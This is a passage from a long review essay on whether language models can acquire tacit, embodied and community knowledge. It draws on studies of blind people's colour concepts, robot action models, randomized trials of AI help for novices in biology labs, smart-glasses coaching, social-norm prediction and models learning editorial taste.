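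The human ratings drew on bodily experience, so some of that experience reached the model through them. But the model could hardly have learned from those ratings how much each test word involves the feet or the mouth. It must have used what it had already learned about those words, so its poor earlier ratings understated what it had learned.

But the improvement was narrow. Another copy, trained on the same kind of information as questions and answers, hardly improved at giving ratings. For taste, even the best copy reached only 0.56. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because most words scored close to zero for taste, which left the model little to learn from.

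Studies have found that models can approximate people's ratings of words for sensation and emotion, but models may still not mention the body unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models to list properties of abstract concepts in their own words, as people had done in earlier experiments, and found a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's. Someone who wants advice about a physical task may therefore get more from specific questions about pressure, temperature or smell than from a general request for instructions.

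### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth show how much a learner can understand about a sense they have never had. According to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), the neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues found that blind people understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. This is nearly the opposite of a common view, going back to the philosopher John Locke, that blind people could learn isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, but not really understand colour. Bedny thinks conversation conveys this kind of understanding better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts.

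Some of this information is in the general patterns of word use. Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, reanalysed a study in which 12 blind and 20 sighted people placed colour words on scales such as cold to hot or unripe to ripe, and added 130 sighted people. The two groups gave very similar answers, though the blind people differed more among themselves. Van Paridon and Lupyan then trained a simple program on fiction. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The position of "blue" between "cold" and "hot" in these numbers helped predict where both groups had put it.

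The program learned a good deal about colour from novelists' sentences that don't mention it, through words that link a colour to a scale, such as "ice" for blue and cold. Van Paridon and Lupyan removed every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, as in "blue with cold". These were about 1 per cent of the text, and the predictions were just as good without them. The predictions became much worse when the researchers removed the sentences containing linking words. Those sentences made up 31 per cent of the text, but the loss of text alone doesn't explain the damage, because removing a different 80 per cent did less harm.

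People also reason about colour in ways that don't depend on such patterns. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups expected more colours in a book of fairy tales than in an instruction manual. One sighted person explained that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while one blind person said that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

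Individual blind people's estimates correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, and individual sighted people's at 0.72. Estimates from a text-only version of GPT-4 correlated with each group's at about 0.5. Hauptman and colleagues could not tell whether the model reasoned from an object's purpose, as the blind people did, or repeated patterns from its training text. The model's explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers, since it justified its answer about manuals by referring to "most I've seen" even though it works only with text.

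Words don't fully convey what people learn by sight. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reviews earlier experiments in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows. In another experiment, most of the blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

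*Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes evidence from brain research that blind and sighted people both have a store of colour knowledge derived from language, and that sighted people have a second store derived from seeing. The difference matters for matching a shirt to a pair of trousers, a task discussed in the *Consensus Paper* (a review of research on abstract concepts). Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, but someone who has never seen colour cannot match the clothes using that knowledge alone. They would first need a person or device to tell them what colour each item is.

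Blind people are an imperfect comparison for a language model because they can touch, hear and move, and they learn by talking with people who can answer their questions. Their success at passing as sighted in the imitation games shows that language can make up for one missing sense, but not whether it can make up for all of them.

### Putting a language model in charge of a robot

Robots offer an imperfect test of how much a model can learn about movement from text. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots carrying out tasks. The result, called a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and produces movements. If text and images contained most of what a robot needs to know, these systems should handle new tasks easily.

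*MotorMind* (2026) reports that the performance of robot models trained on recorded demonstrations still depends on how well the recordings cover the task, and that a new setting or a different robot body commonly requires new demonstrations. A July review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), singles out two-handed work because it is difficult to infer from language how the hands should coordinate.

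*Zero-WAM* (2026) measured this in a simulation with 50 two-handed tasks. It used 43 for training and held back seven, which included opening unfamiliar objects and stacking blocks. Its system, which uses videos of people, succeeded in 47 per cent of its attempts at the unseen tasks. Two other systems succeeded in 17 and 11 per cent, and neither ever stacked three blocks. The videos may explain much of the gap, but the systems differ in other ways too.

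*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) suggests that general models have learned more about handling objects than these figures imply. The researchers gave Qwen-3.8-27B, a model trained on text and images, a written explanation of how its commands would move a robot, and it carried out tasks without any demonstrations. Specialised robot models needed about 30 demonstrations to match it. When the researchers changed the objects and their positions, models trained on 50 demonstrations got clearly worse, while Qwen did nearly as well as before.

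The strongest general models can do even more, at least in simulation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot model trained for a contest of simulated housework. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, solved some tasks that the robot model could not, so 14 of the 100 tasks were given to an agent that used GPT-6 Astra.

These successes depended on vision and on a way of turning commands into motion. A model can decide from general knowledge that a cup should go in the sink, and from the image where to grip it. It doesn't have to work out how much current each motor needs if existing software does that. A simulation may also give a slow controller as much time as it needs, but a real bicycle would fall over during the delay. This fits Collins's idea that people can't ride by formula because of the speed required, though none of these experiments tested it directly.

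Demonstrations and trial and error add information about what happens when a particular body acts on a particular object. A recording pairs each movement with its result, such as a loose grip with a slipping cup. Text seldom includes these pairings. A nurse may write that a vein needs only gentle pressure, but how much force is gentle depends on the needle, the patient and the hand.

### What reading can and cannot replace

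Text conveys much of what people learn about the world through their bodies and senses, including which colours look alike, which notes sound alike, what an action is for and what order to do things in. Text-trained models do less well on taste, timbre and the part each limb plays in an action, though human ratings can recover some of what they otherwise fail to produce. Images matter most when the answer depends on particular objects, such as whether a shirt matches a pair of trousers or where a robot can find a cup. General knowledge of colours or cups isn't enough to answer these questions.

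Continuous physical adjustment has to be learned through practice, unless an engineer can supply an accurate enough formula and a machine fast enough to use it. A machine can use the results of practice done by others. The developers of π0.5, a robot model, released its parameters in September 2025, and the two best entries in that year's household contest were built on it. The parameters contain skill in a form that can be copied exactly, even though nobody can read them as a set of rules. Collins can call them an explicit description, and Cheng can point out that they explain nothing to a reader.

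People can't copy a skill this way. A cyclist who downloaded every number from a robot that rides perfectly would be no better at balancing and would still have to practise on a bicycle. Copying between robots also has limits, since a robot with different arms often needs its own demonstrations.

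## Does a model's advice help a beginner do hands-on work?

People have to practise a physical skill to learn it, but a beginner can still improve with advice from a coach who never played the sport. An adult who has never held a pipette, a tool for moving small, exact volumes of liquid, has made similar movements when pouring drinks, squeezing droppers and pressing buttons. At first, this person mostly needs to know what to do, in what order, with which materials, and what it means when something fails. A model can explain all of that, and the learner can pick up the rest through practice.

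A beginner who uses a model for help may fail at an experiment because the advice was bad, because they never thought to ask the right question, or because their hands couldn't carry out good advice. Collins's account of somatic knowledge explains only the last of these.

In a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model from 2024, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model finished and one without it did. If the model made no difference, at least three of the four finishers would still be in the model group about one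 time in four.

After a second attempt, four people using the model had finished. The paper reports that three people in the internet group had finished, but the attempts it describes add up to two. A caption from the paper, quoted in the commentary *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), also implies three. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, so these totals don't show what beginners could do alone.

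The commentary's title comes from an earlier version of the set-up, in which volunteers could talk to ChatGPT and show it video. The model kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The location of a machine's buttons is very explicit knowledge, and it is normally in the manual. The model apparently lacked this detail about the particular machine and guessed based on machines in general. Switching to o1, with a mode that researches a question at length before answering, seemed to fix the problem, but the volunteers found its answers so detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

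### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start, these models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, two weeks before the end. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked some questions.

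Every participant had four hours of training in using language models, but no biology training apart from safety. For each task they were given a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included things they didn't need. They had to find a method themselves and could try as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The trial's main test was whether a person completed all three of the cell, DNA and virus tasks. The table combines the paper's figures with those from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

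| Task | Succeeded with internet and models | Succeeded with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (keeping cells alive) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (assembling DNA) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Cell culture, cloning and virus production together | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row counts the people who finished, four with models and five without. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8 per cent against 6.6. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

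Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. The real rates were much lower, so a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The results show that mid-2025 models did not get a large share of beginners through the whole sequence in eight weeks, but they don't rule out an effect on a beginner's small chance of finishing.

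The individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at some of them. For cell culture, the P value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6 per cent of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without (P = 0.025). But this comparison leaves out people who gave up, and having a model might have affected who gave up. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

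After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical analysis that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that access to models multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 86 per cent. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within the tasks. But the same people took all the steps, and nobody could reach a late step without completing the earlier ones, so a few abler people in one group could have put it ahead almost everywhere. A modest benefit is the best guess from these results, but no benefit is still possible.

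Most forecasters had expected more beginners to finish. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the main result before it was known. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of beginners would finish without models and 27 per cent with them. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, while 30 people with strong forecasting records gave medians of 8 and 16. These groups are small, so their order could be partly luck. But the virologists' error would fit Collins's observation that people who know how to do something often don't realise what a newcomer needs to hear. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of beginners using 2026 models to finish if someone repeated the trial.

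### What held the beginners back

Unwritten physical know-how was probably not the main obstacle. If it had been, cell culture should have been one of the hardest tasks, because scientists usually learn sterile technique, and how to recognize healthy cells by sight, from a mentor in the laboratory. Yet more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. More than four in five failed at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is choosing the right pieces and materials from a list.

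This gives some support to Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that people in their field rely too much on beginners' inexperience to prevent misuse of biology. The low completion rate for the whole sequence is evidence against their view, at least for beginners given eight weeks and 2025 models.

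Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos show the speed and angle of a hand, which people seldom describe in writing, so this result fits the idea that words convey movement poorly. It isn't strong evidence for that idea, because videos also show which machine to use and what a dish of healthy cells looks like, which a beginner may not know even if they have the physical skill. Participants with access to models also compared YouTube with each model separately, and they used models more often than any single website.

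In DNA assembly, according to Hong and colleagues, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. This was a different kind of problem, a failure of explicit knowledge, because a DNA sequence is a string of letters that a computer can compare with another string. People with models first requested supplies sooner than people without them, but were about equally likely to request the correct ones.

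*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) is an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The researchers found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of hands-on know-how was not the only barrier. They also report that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In their comparison, a 2026 model recommends the correct DNA pieces and method where a mid-2025 model got both wrong. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much a current model would help with this task. Better advice could help a lot, since so many beginners failed at the task, but only another trial with beginners would show how much it improves their results in the laboratory.

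Participants also had trouble getting good answers out of the models, though they used them often, averaging 23 prompts a day. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, even though a photograph could show a model what a beginner can't describe. More images might not have helped, because neither the number of images nor the amount of use predicted who succeeded at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

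A specialist who receives a wrong answer may notice the error or know what to ask next, but a beginner often can't do either. One of the trial's senior authors writes in an article for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the trial measured what the models could do and how well people used them together, so it may understate what skilled users could get from the same models.

Another trial shows how much of the difficulty lay in turning a model's answer into laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners written biology problems and a choice of models from about the same period, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio is large partly because accuracy without models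 was low. The newsletter *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at about 5 per cent without models and 17 per cent with them.

The models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them, so people were missing out on good answers even when the task was only written. The two trials had different participants and measured different things, so we can't subtract one gain from the other to find the effect of the laboratory. The gain might shrink there because an experiment needs a long series of correct actions, while a written problem needs only a correct answer. If each of 20 steps went right 90 per cent of the time, the whole series would go right only 12 per cent of the time. Trying again helps if the beginner can tell which step failed, but that is hard to work out from dead cells alone.

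### Coaching with a camera

A model that receives only text depends on the learner to report what happened. A beginner who contaminates a sample without noticing will not mention it, and the model may then suggest the wrong cause. Some researchers are trying to solve this by giving the model video of the work.

The best-known example is *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by scientists at Stanford and Princeton. The system uses glasses that weigh less than 85 grams and stream video of what the wearer is doing. It sends five- to ten-second clips to a model, which compares them with the written procedure. The glasses then display the next step or warn of a mistake, such as a lapse in sterile technique or a wrong waiting time.

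Cong and colleagues found that general models were not good enough at following laboratory work on video and spotting errors in it. Seven researchers filmed more than 200 sessions, and experts marked the errors. On a scale from 0 to 5, the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 2.86 for working out the procedure from a video, and both it and GPT-4o scored only about 2 for spotting problems. Cong and colleagues then trained their own model on laboratory videos, and the largest version detected errors with more than 90 per cent accuracy in videos it hadn't seen. It had learned partly from other videos in the same collection, so it might do less well in an unfamiliar laboratory.

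There is much less evidence on whether the glasses improve people's work. LabOS recorded experts as they made cells produce more of a certain protein, then coached junior scientists through the same experiment. Cong and colleagues report that the juniors reached "over 80% efficiency", but they don't report how many juniors took part or how similar people did without the glasses. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* adds that the juniors had trained with LabOS for a week, and that Cong couldn't tell their results from the experts'. Cong leads the project, so an independent assessor would have been more convincing. The juniors had also presumably used a pipette before, unlike most of the beginners in the 2025 trial. Kourosh Darvish, a scientist in Toronto who did not work on LabOS, called the work promising but told the magazine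 that the field needs common standards for evaluating it.

Even if the juniors succeeded because of LabOS, that wouldn't show that the model already knew the craft. The system had recorded experts first, so it could pass on timings and small habits that the written procedure left out. That would still be useful. In *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice*, Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann (2025) describe a system they built for the same purpose, which links written procedures to video and speech from the laboratory. They point out that such know-how is rarely documented, and that academic laboratories keep losing it through frequent staff turnover. Much of it is relational tacit knowledge, which a camera can record even if the expert never mentions it.

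Newer general models still scored poorly on this kind of work in *LabOPBench* (2026), a set of laboratory questions published in October. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored below 50 per cent on 16 questions about monitoring an experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 85 per cent on 14 questions about experiment notes, so its weakness did not extend to all laboratory work. With so few questions, one or two answers change a score noticeably. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since then.

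A survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT suggests that scientists use AI a great deal but find it less helpful in the laboratory than in the rest of their work. Hall reported the survey in September 2026 in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

A camera can also limit a coach who knows the work well. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a test in which ambulance crews wore smart glasses during simulated emergencies while doctors elsewhere watched the video and gave instructions. The researchers enrolled 35 ambulance workers and 11 doctors, and analysed 15 teams. Communication broke down less often with the glasses than over the radio, but calls took longer than by phone. Shared visual attention between the doctor and the wearer averaged only 55.6 per cent, and doctors missed some views they needed. The rest of the crew also overheard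 less of the conversation. The researchers didn't measure whether patients would have fared better. An AI coach using the same glasses would have the same restricted view.

Coaching through camera glasses should work best when a mistake is visible and there is time to correct it, as when a learner reaches for the wrong tube. A system that examines a clip every five to ten seconds is too slow to correct a learner who is already pushing too hard. A model could have warned the Norwegian nursing students beforehand that real veins are not like latex ones, but a camera in glasses couldn't have seen the needle tip under the skin during the attempt. A coach would need a sensor in the needle or under a practice vein to detect how far the needle had gone.

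## Can a model acquire the unstated judgement of a community?

Judging what other people will accept takes collective tacit knowledge, which Collins considers the hard limit for machines because a newcomer gets it only by joining a community. Cameras and sensors can supply some of what a learner discovers by hand, but not this knowledge. A text-trained model has never joined a community, but it has been trained on the writing of a vast number of them.

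### Growing up in groups

Collins pictures society as a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole at every scale. His example is a cauliflower, whose florets are made of smaller florets. Everybody belongs to the largest group, whose members share ubiquitous expertise such as a native language and a moral code. Scientists form a smaller group within it, physicists a group within science, and the people who try to detect gravitational waves a group within physics. At every level, newcomers learn by mixing with members.

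People who have something in common are not necessarily a group in this sense. People who wear shoelaces, for example, have nothing unstated to teach one another, so anyone can pass as one of them by lying. Passing as a gravitational-wave physicist under questioning by a real one is much harder.

In his 2024 paper, Collins divides this education into three stages. Small children acquire most of that ubiquitous expertise at home. School adds written language and some technical ideas, and a university or an apprenticeship adds the language and skills of a specialism. A language model starts from written text, so in this scheme it begins late in the school stage and misses the home stage.

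Collins speculates that children learn what truth is at home. If a parent called a rattle by a different name each day, the child would learn neither the word nor the idea that some descriptions are right. A good upbringing is therefore a narrow one, in which a few trusted people describe the world in the same way, and he thinks a research team works like a family in this way. A model is instead trained on text from every group at once, including cranks and propagandists. Collins imagines a newborn who can read and has only the internet to learn from. He argues that even this child, who is conscious, would form no stable picture of the world, so a lack of consciousness can't fully explain what goes wrong in a model.

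The argument is meant to explain why models make things up. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his, but one didn't seem to exist and two had titles altered from other people's books. A referee objected that a later version no longer did this. Collins replied that developers could fix that problem by checking titles against a list, and that if they had found a deeper fix, he wanted to know how it worked. His request is reasonable, but his reply makes the theory hard to refute, because he can treat an improvement as either a patch or a new form of socialisation.

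A model can also read every group's texts without blending their views. Suppose half the texts that contain the words "the speed of light is" continue with "constant", and the other half, written by opponents of relativity, continue with "variable". A model that ignores where a text comes from does best by giving each word a probability of one half, for a penalty of 0.69. A model that uses the journal's name and the author's style to give the right word a probability of 0.95 gets a penalty of 0.05. Training therefore pushes a model to tell groups apart. Collins accepts that models separate languages and writing styles in this way, and it isn't obvious why they wouldn't also separate physicists from cranks.

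But telling groups apart doesn't settle which of them to believe. A model that can continue both kinds of text still needs something to make it answer as the physicist would. Post-training partly does this, and Collins's description of it as late socialisation seems apt.

An earlier version of Collins's argument has already failed. He argued in a book that systems that learn from patterns in data could never master human language unless they took part in society. One of his examples was a cricketer's remark, "I field at short leg", which Google Translate turned into Chinese and back as "I'm on short legs". It did better with Hindi, whose speakers play cricket. Baum reviewed the book in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He thought Collins was probably right about the techniques of the time, but suspected that advanced AI would need relatively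 little interaction with people. In a survey Baum helped run about a decade earlier, most specialists in general AI thought that exchanging text or speech would be enough interaction. Models have since become fluent without taking part in society. Collins calls their progress startling, and his claim is now more about judgement than fluency.

### A paper that physicists put aside

Collins's best example of such judgement comes from gravitational-wave physics, where detectors send laser light through a vacuum. In a 2014 study, he sent a small group of physicists a paper in which a university physics professor argued that instruments of this kind could not work, and asked whether they would follow it up. One called the paper "professionally done" and praised its clear figures and equations, but they all chose not to study it further.

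Collins and Thorne list eight reasons. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, and had never come across an article like this one by him. He had little record of scientific achievement. The journal and the paper repeatedly cited the same small circle of people. Something about the style was off. The paper was also a typical attack on relativity, a cause that physicists consider long outdated. Collins himself added the remaining reason, that training directs physicists' attention to some journals and assumptions and away from others.

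Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of this judgement as collective tacit knowledge, which physicists pick up in conversations that language models don't take part in. Such judgement is hard to turn into a rule. For example, a program could count how often authors cite themselves, but somebody would have to decide how much is too much, and Collins and Thorne point out that their own paper cites Collins a great deal.

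Several of the other reasons look easier for a model. "Never heard of the journal" depends on what a physicist has read, and a model trained on most of physics will also have seen some journals often and others rarely. It can also look up an author's record. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria from written sources alone. Software already did a crude version of this by 2015. According to *Automating the Horae* (2016), Paul Ginsparg, the founder of the preprint server arXiv, described a neural network that quickly identified bad papers, and acknowledged that it immediately flagged papers on outdated topics.

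Collins and Thorne object that a filter based on what is common would also reject every new idea. Physicists sometimes make exceptions for even a wild idea, and are more likely to when its author has earned respect. Collins and Thorne's example is Joe Weber, whose claim that his metal-bar detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed received some attention from other physicists. Two physicists in the study mentioned the risk of missing an unrecognised genius. A good judge has to know when to make an exception, and counting common topics can't show when. But a modern language model does far more than count topics, so whether it can recognise a worthwhile exception needs to be tested.

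Collins and Thorne tested 20 models on their apocalypse puzzle but none on the fringe paper, so their claim about this kind of judgement rests on an argument about how models learn, not on test results. Testing models on the original paper now would be unfair to Collins. Detectors of the kind it attacked recorded gravitational waves in 2015, so a current model could reject the paper using evidence that the physicists didn't have. A better test would use new fringe and mainstream papers, with and without the names of the author and journal, and compare the model's choices with those of specialists. It should include some odd papers that specialists chose to read.

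### Reading in church

Everyday manners are a harder case for a learner without a childhood. Collins puts them at the top of his fractal, among the things nearly everyone learns early. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.5 on 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, which combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations. GPT-4.5 had to estimate the average rating each scenario received from a group of 555 Americans, each of whom had scored 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

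GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group's average ratings by a mean of 0.68 points, a smaller error than any of the 555 people made. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, like the people's ratings, it still beat 553 of the people. Three other models from 2025 beat at least 96 per cent of them.

The comparison was not quite equal, because the model had to predict an average while the people had given their own opinions. They might have come closer to the average if the researchers had asked them to guess what others would say. Strimling and colleagues argue that a rating of what is appropriate is already an estimate of a shared standard. That is partly true, but each person's rating also reflects some personal taste. A model trained on the writing of millions of people can average out these differences, which was probably an advantage in this task.

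The model made some odd mistakes. It gave reading in church 2.73 points, while the American participants gave it 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the model's rating reflected reading a novel. The model also rated mumbling at the cinema much lower than people did, perhaps because "mumble" is usually a criticism, even though mumbling may be the most considerate way to speak there. When one model misjudged a scenario, the others tended to err in the same direction.

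Training on text from every group becomes a handicap when the groups disagree. Three of the same researchers tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 kinds of behaviour in ten situations each, and asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the average ratings in each society. The differences between societies in the models' estimates were less than half as large as those in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey ratings at only 0.23 to 0.33.

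When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States. Asking in the local language helped a little. But none of the models reproduced the difference between Algerians' and Saudis' answers to the same Arabic questionnaire, whether asked in English or Arabic.

These results fit Collins's worry about a learner that belongs to no particular community, but the pattern of successes fits it less well. The models did fairly well on kissing and flirting, and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. If they failed because they had never grown up in a society, they should have found kissing as hard to judge as reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, but they call this provisional because the study covered only 15 kinds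 of behaviour. They also can't tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to turn it into numbers.

The survey is imperfect because about 70 per cent of respondents were students. This is unlikely to explain the result, since asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates. Few people could do the task for all 90 societies either, but an Algerian needs to know only how Algerians behave.

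Models may also predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size in other social settings. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. The simulated participants' responses shifted in the same direction as the real participants' responses, but the size of the shift matched less reliably.

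### Stated criteria against recorded choices

Averages of opinion give little information about how a community judges new work. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of that judgement people can express as criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements of them by real communities, and turned these into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, from mathematics to jokes. Some judgements were gatekeepers' decisions, such as whether a journal or conference accepted a paper. Others were prizes, editors' selections or readers' votes.

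For each task they compared three models:

- One could use only checks that a computer program can carry out, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs.
- A second could also use criteria stated in words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud. A language model read each text and scored it on every criterion.
- The full model had the scores and also the text itself, and trained directly on the community's choices. Nobody had to tell it why readers preferred one story to another.

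The articulability gap is the full model's advantage over the one that relies on stated criteria. One task used short stories that members of an online forum had written from prompts, and asked which ones readers had voted up. To score a model, the researchers calculated how often it would rank a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5. Stated criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the gap was 0.127. Measured from chance, the stated criteria carried

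(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

of the preference that the full model could predict. The other 43 per cent was in the readers' choices but not in the criteria.

The researchers looked for more criteria in case the gap only meant that they had missed some. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that searching indefinitely would raise it only to 0.668. Better judges and better ways of combining the scores didn't close the gap either. But the full model may have learned cues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day a story was posted. As the researchers removed these cues, its score fell towards 0.73. With that figure in the calculation, stated criteria account for about 72 per cent, so the gap is real, but its size depends a good deal on which cues count as misleading.

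Stated criteria accounted for at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, law and journalism, and a lower share in fiction and academic peer review. Surprisingly, criteria such as misdirection accounted for about 85 per cent of the predictable preference in votes on one joke forum.

The result for jokes shows that the usefulness of stated criteria depends heavily on the judge. "Misdirection" is useful only to a judge who can recognise it, and the language model that did the scoring had already learned a lot about jokes from its training text. Collins makes much the same point about explicit knowledge in general. Even the model that relied on stated criteria therefore probably used some unstated knowledge.

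The study's strongest evidence for Collins's view is that the gap tended to be wider when more people took part in a judgement (a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues connect this with collective tacit knowledge. But the number of judges doesn't measure how large or close-knit a community is. Thousands of strangers voting on a story are not much like the closed groups of physicists Collins has in mind. Peer review also has one of the widest gaps, even though only a few reviewers decide a paper's fate, and the researchers attribute that gap to small, inward-looking communities setting the standards.

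Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations for the gap but did not show what it contains. When two people read texts that scored well under the full model but not under the stated criteria, they often named clear writing, a twist or a new idea. People can put these qualities into words, but a judge can't recognise a new idea without knowing the old ones, and the full model had read thousands of earlier texts from the same community.

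The study provides evidence both for and against Collins. As he would expect, someone who had only the stated criteria would misjudge what the community likes. But the full model, which started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model released in 2024, learned part of what the criteria left out without talking to any members. When the model and the stated criteria disagreed about which of several papers would be cited most, the model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. It had to learn from the members' choices, so it still depended on the community continuing to make them. Nobody knows how much shared judgement the model cannot learn, because the gap between 0.792 and a perfect score also includes chance and individual taste.

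### What editors accept

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue against Collins more directly in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They call the judgement of journal editors and reviewers a standard example of collective tacit knowledge, and argue that the record of what each journal published contains enough of that judgement for a model to learn it.

The researchers reduced published articles to short descriptions of the research question and the theory behind it, leaving out the methods, results, author and journal. The task was to identify which of four journal tiers had published each article. For management research, they trained models on 4,479 examples and tested them on 120 newer ones. They gave the same test to 48 editors and editorial board members, who judged eight articles each. They also gave it to 11 leading general models, with written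 instructions based on experts' criteria.

| Who judged the management articles | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 general models | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Best general model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Majority vote of experts, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 | 46.7% |
| Best model trained on recent articles | 59.2% |

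The best of the trained models was small, with four billion parameters. Gong and colleagues also tried rewarding a model for reasoning to the right answer, but it reached only 40.3 per cent. Training on examples alone worked better, as expected if the standard is hard to put into words, though another way of training the reasoning might have done better.

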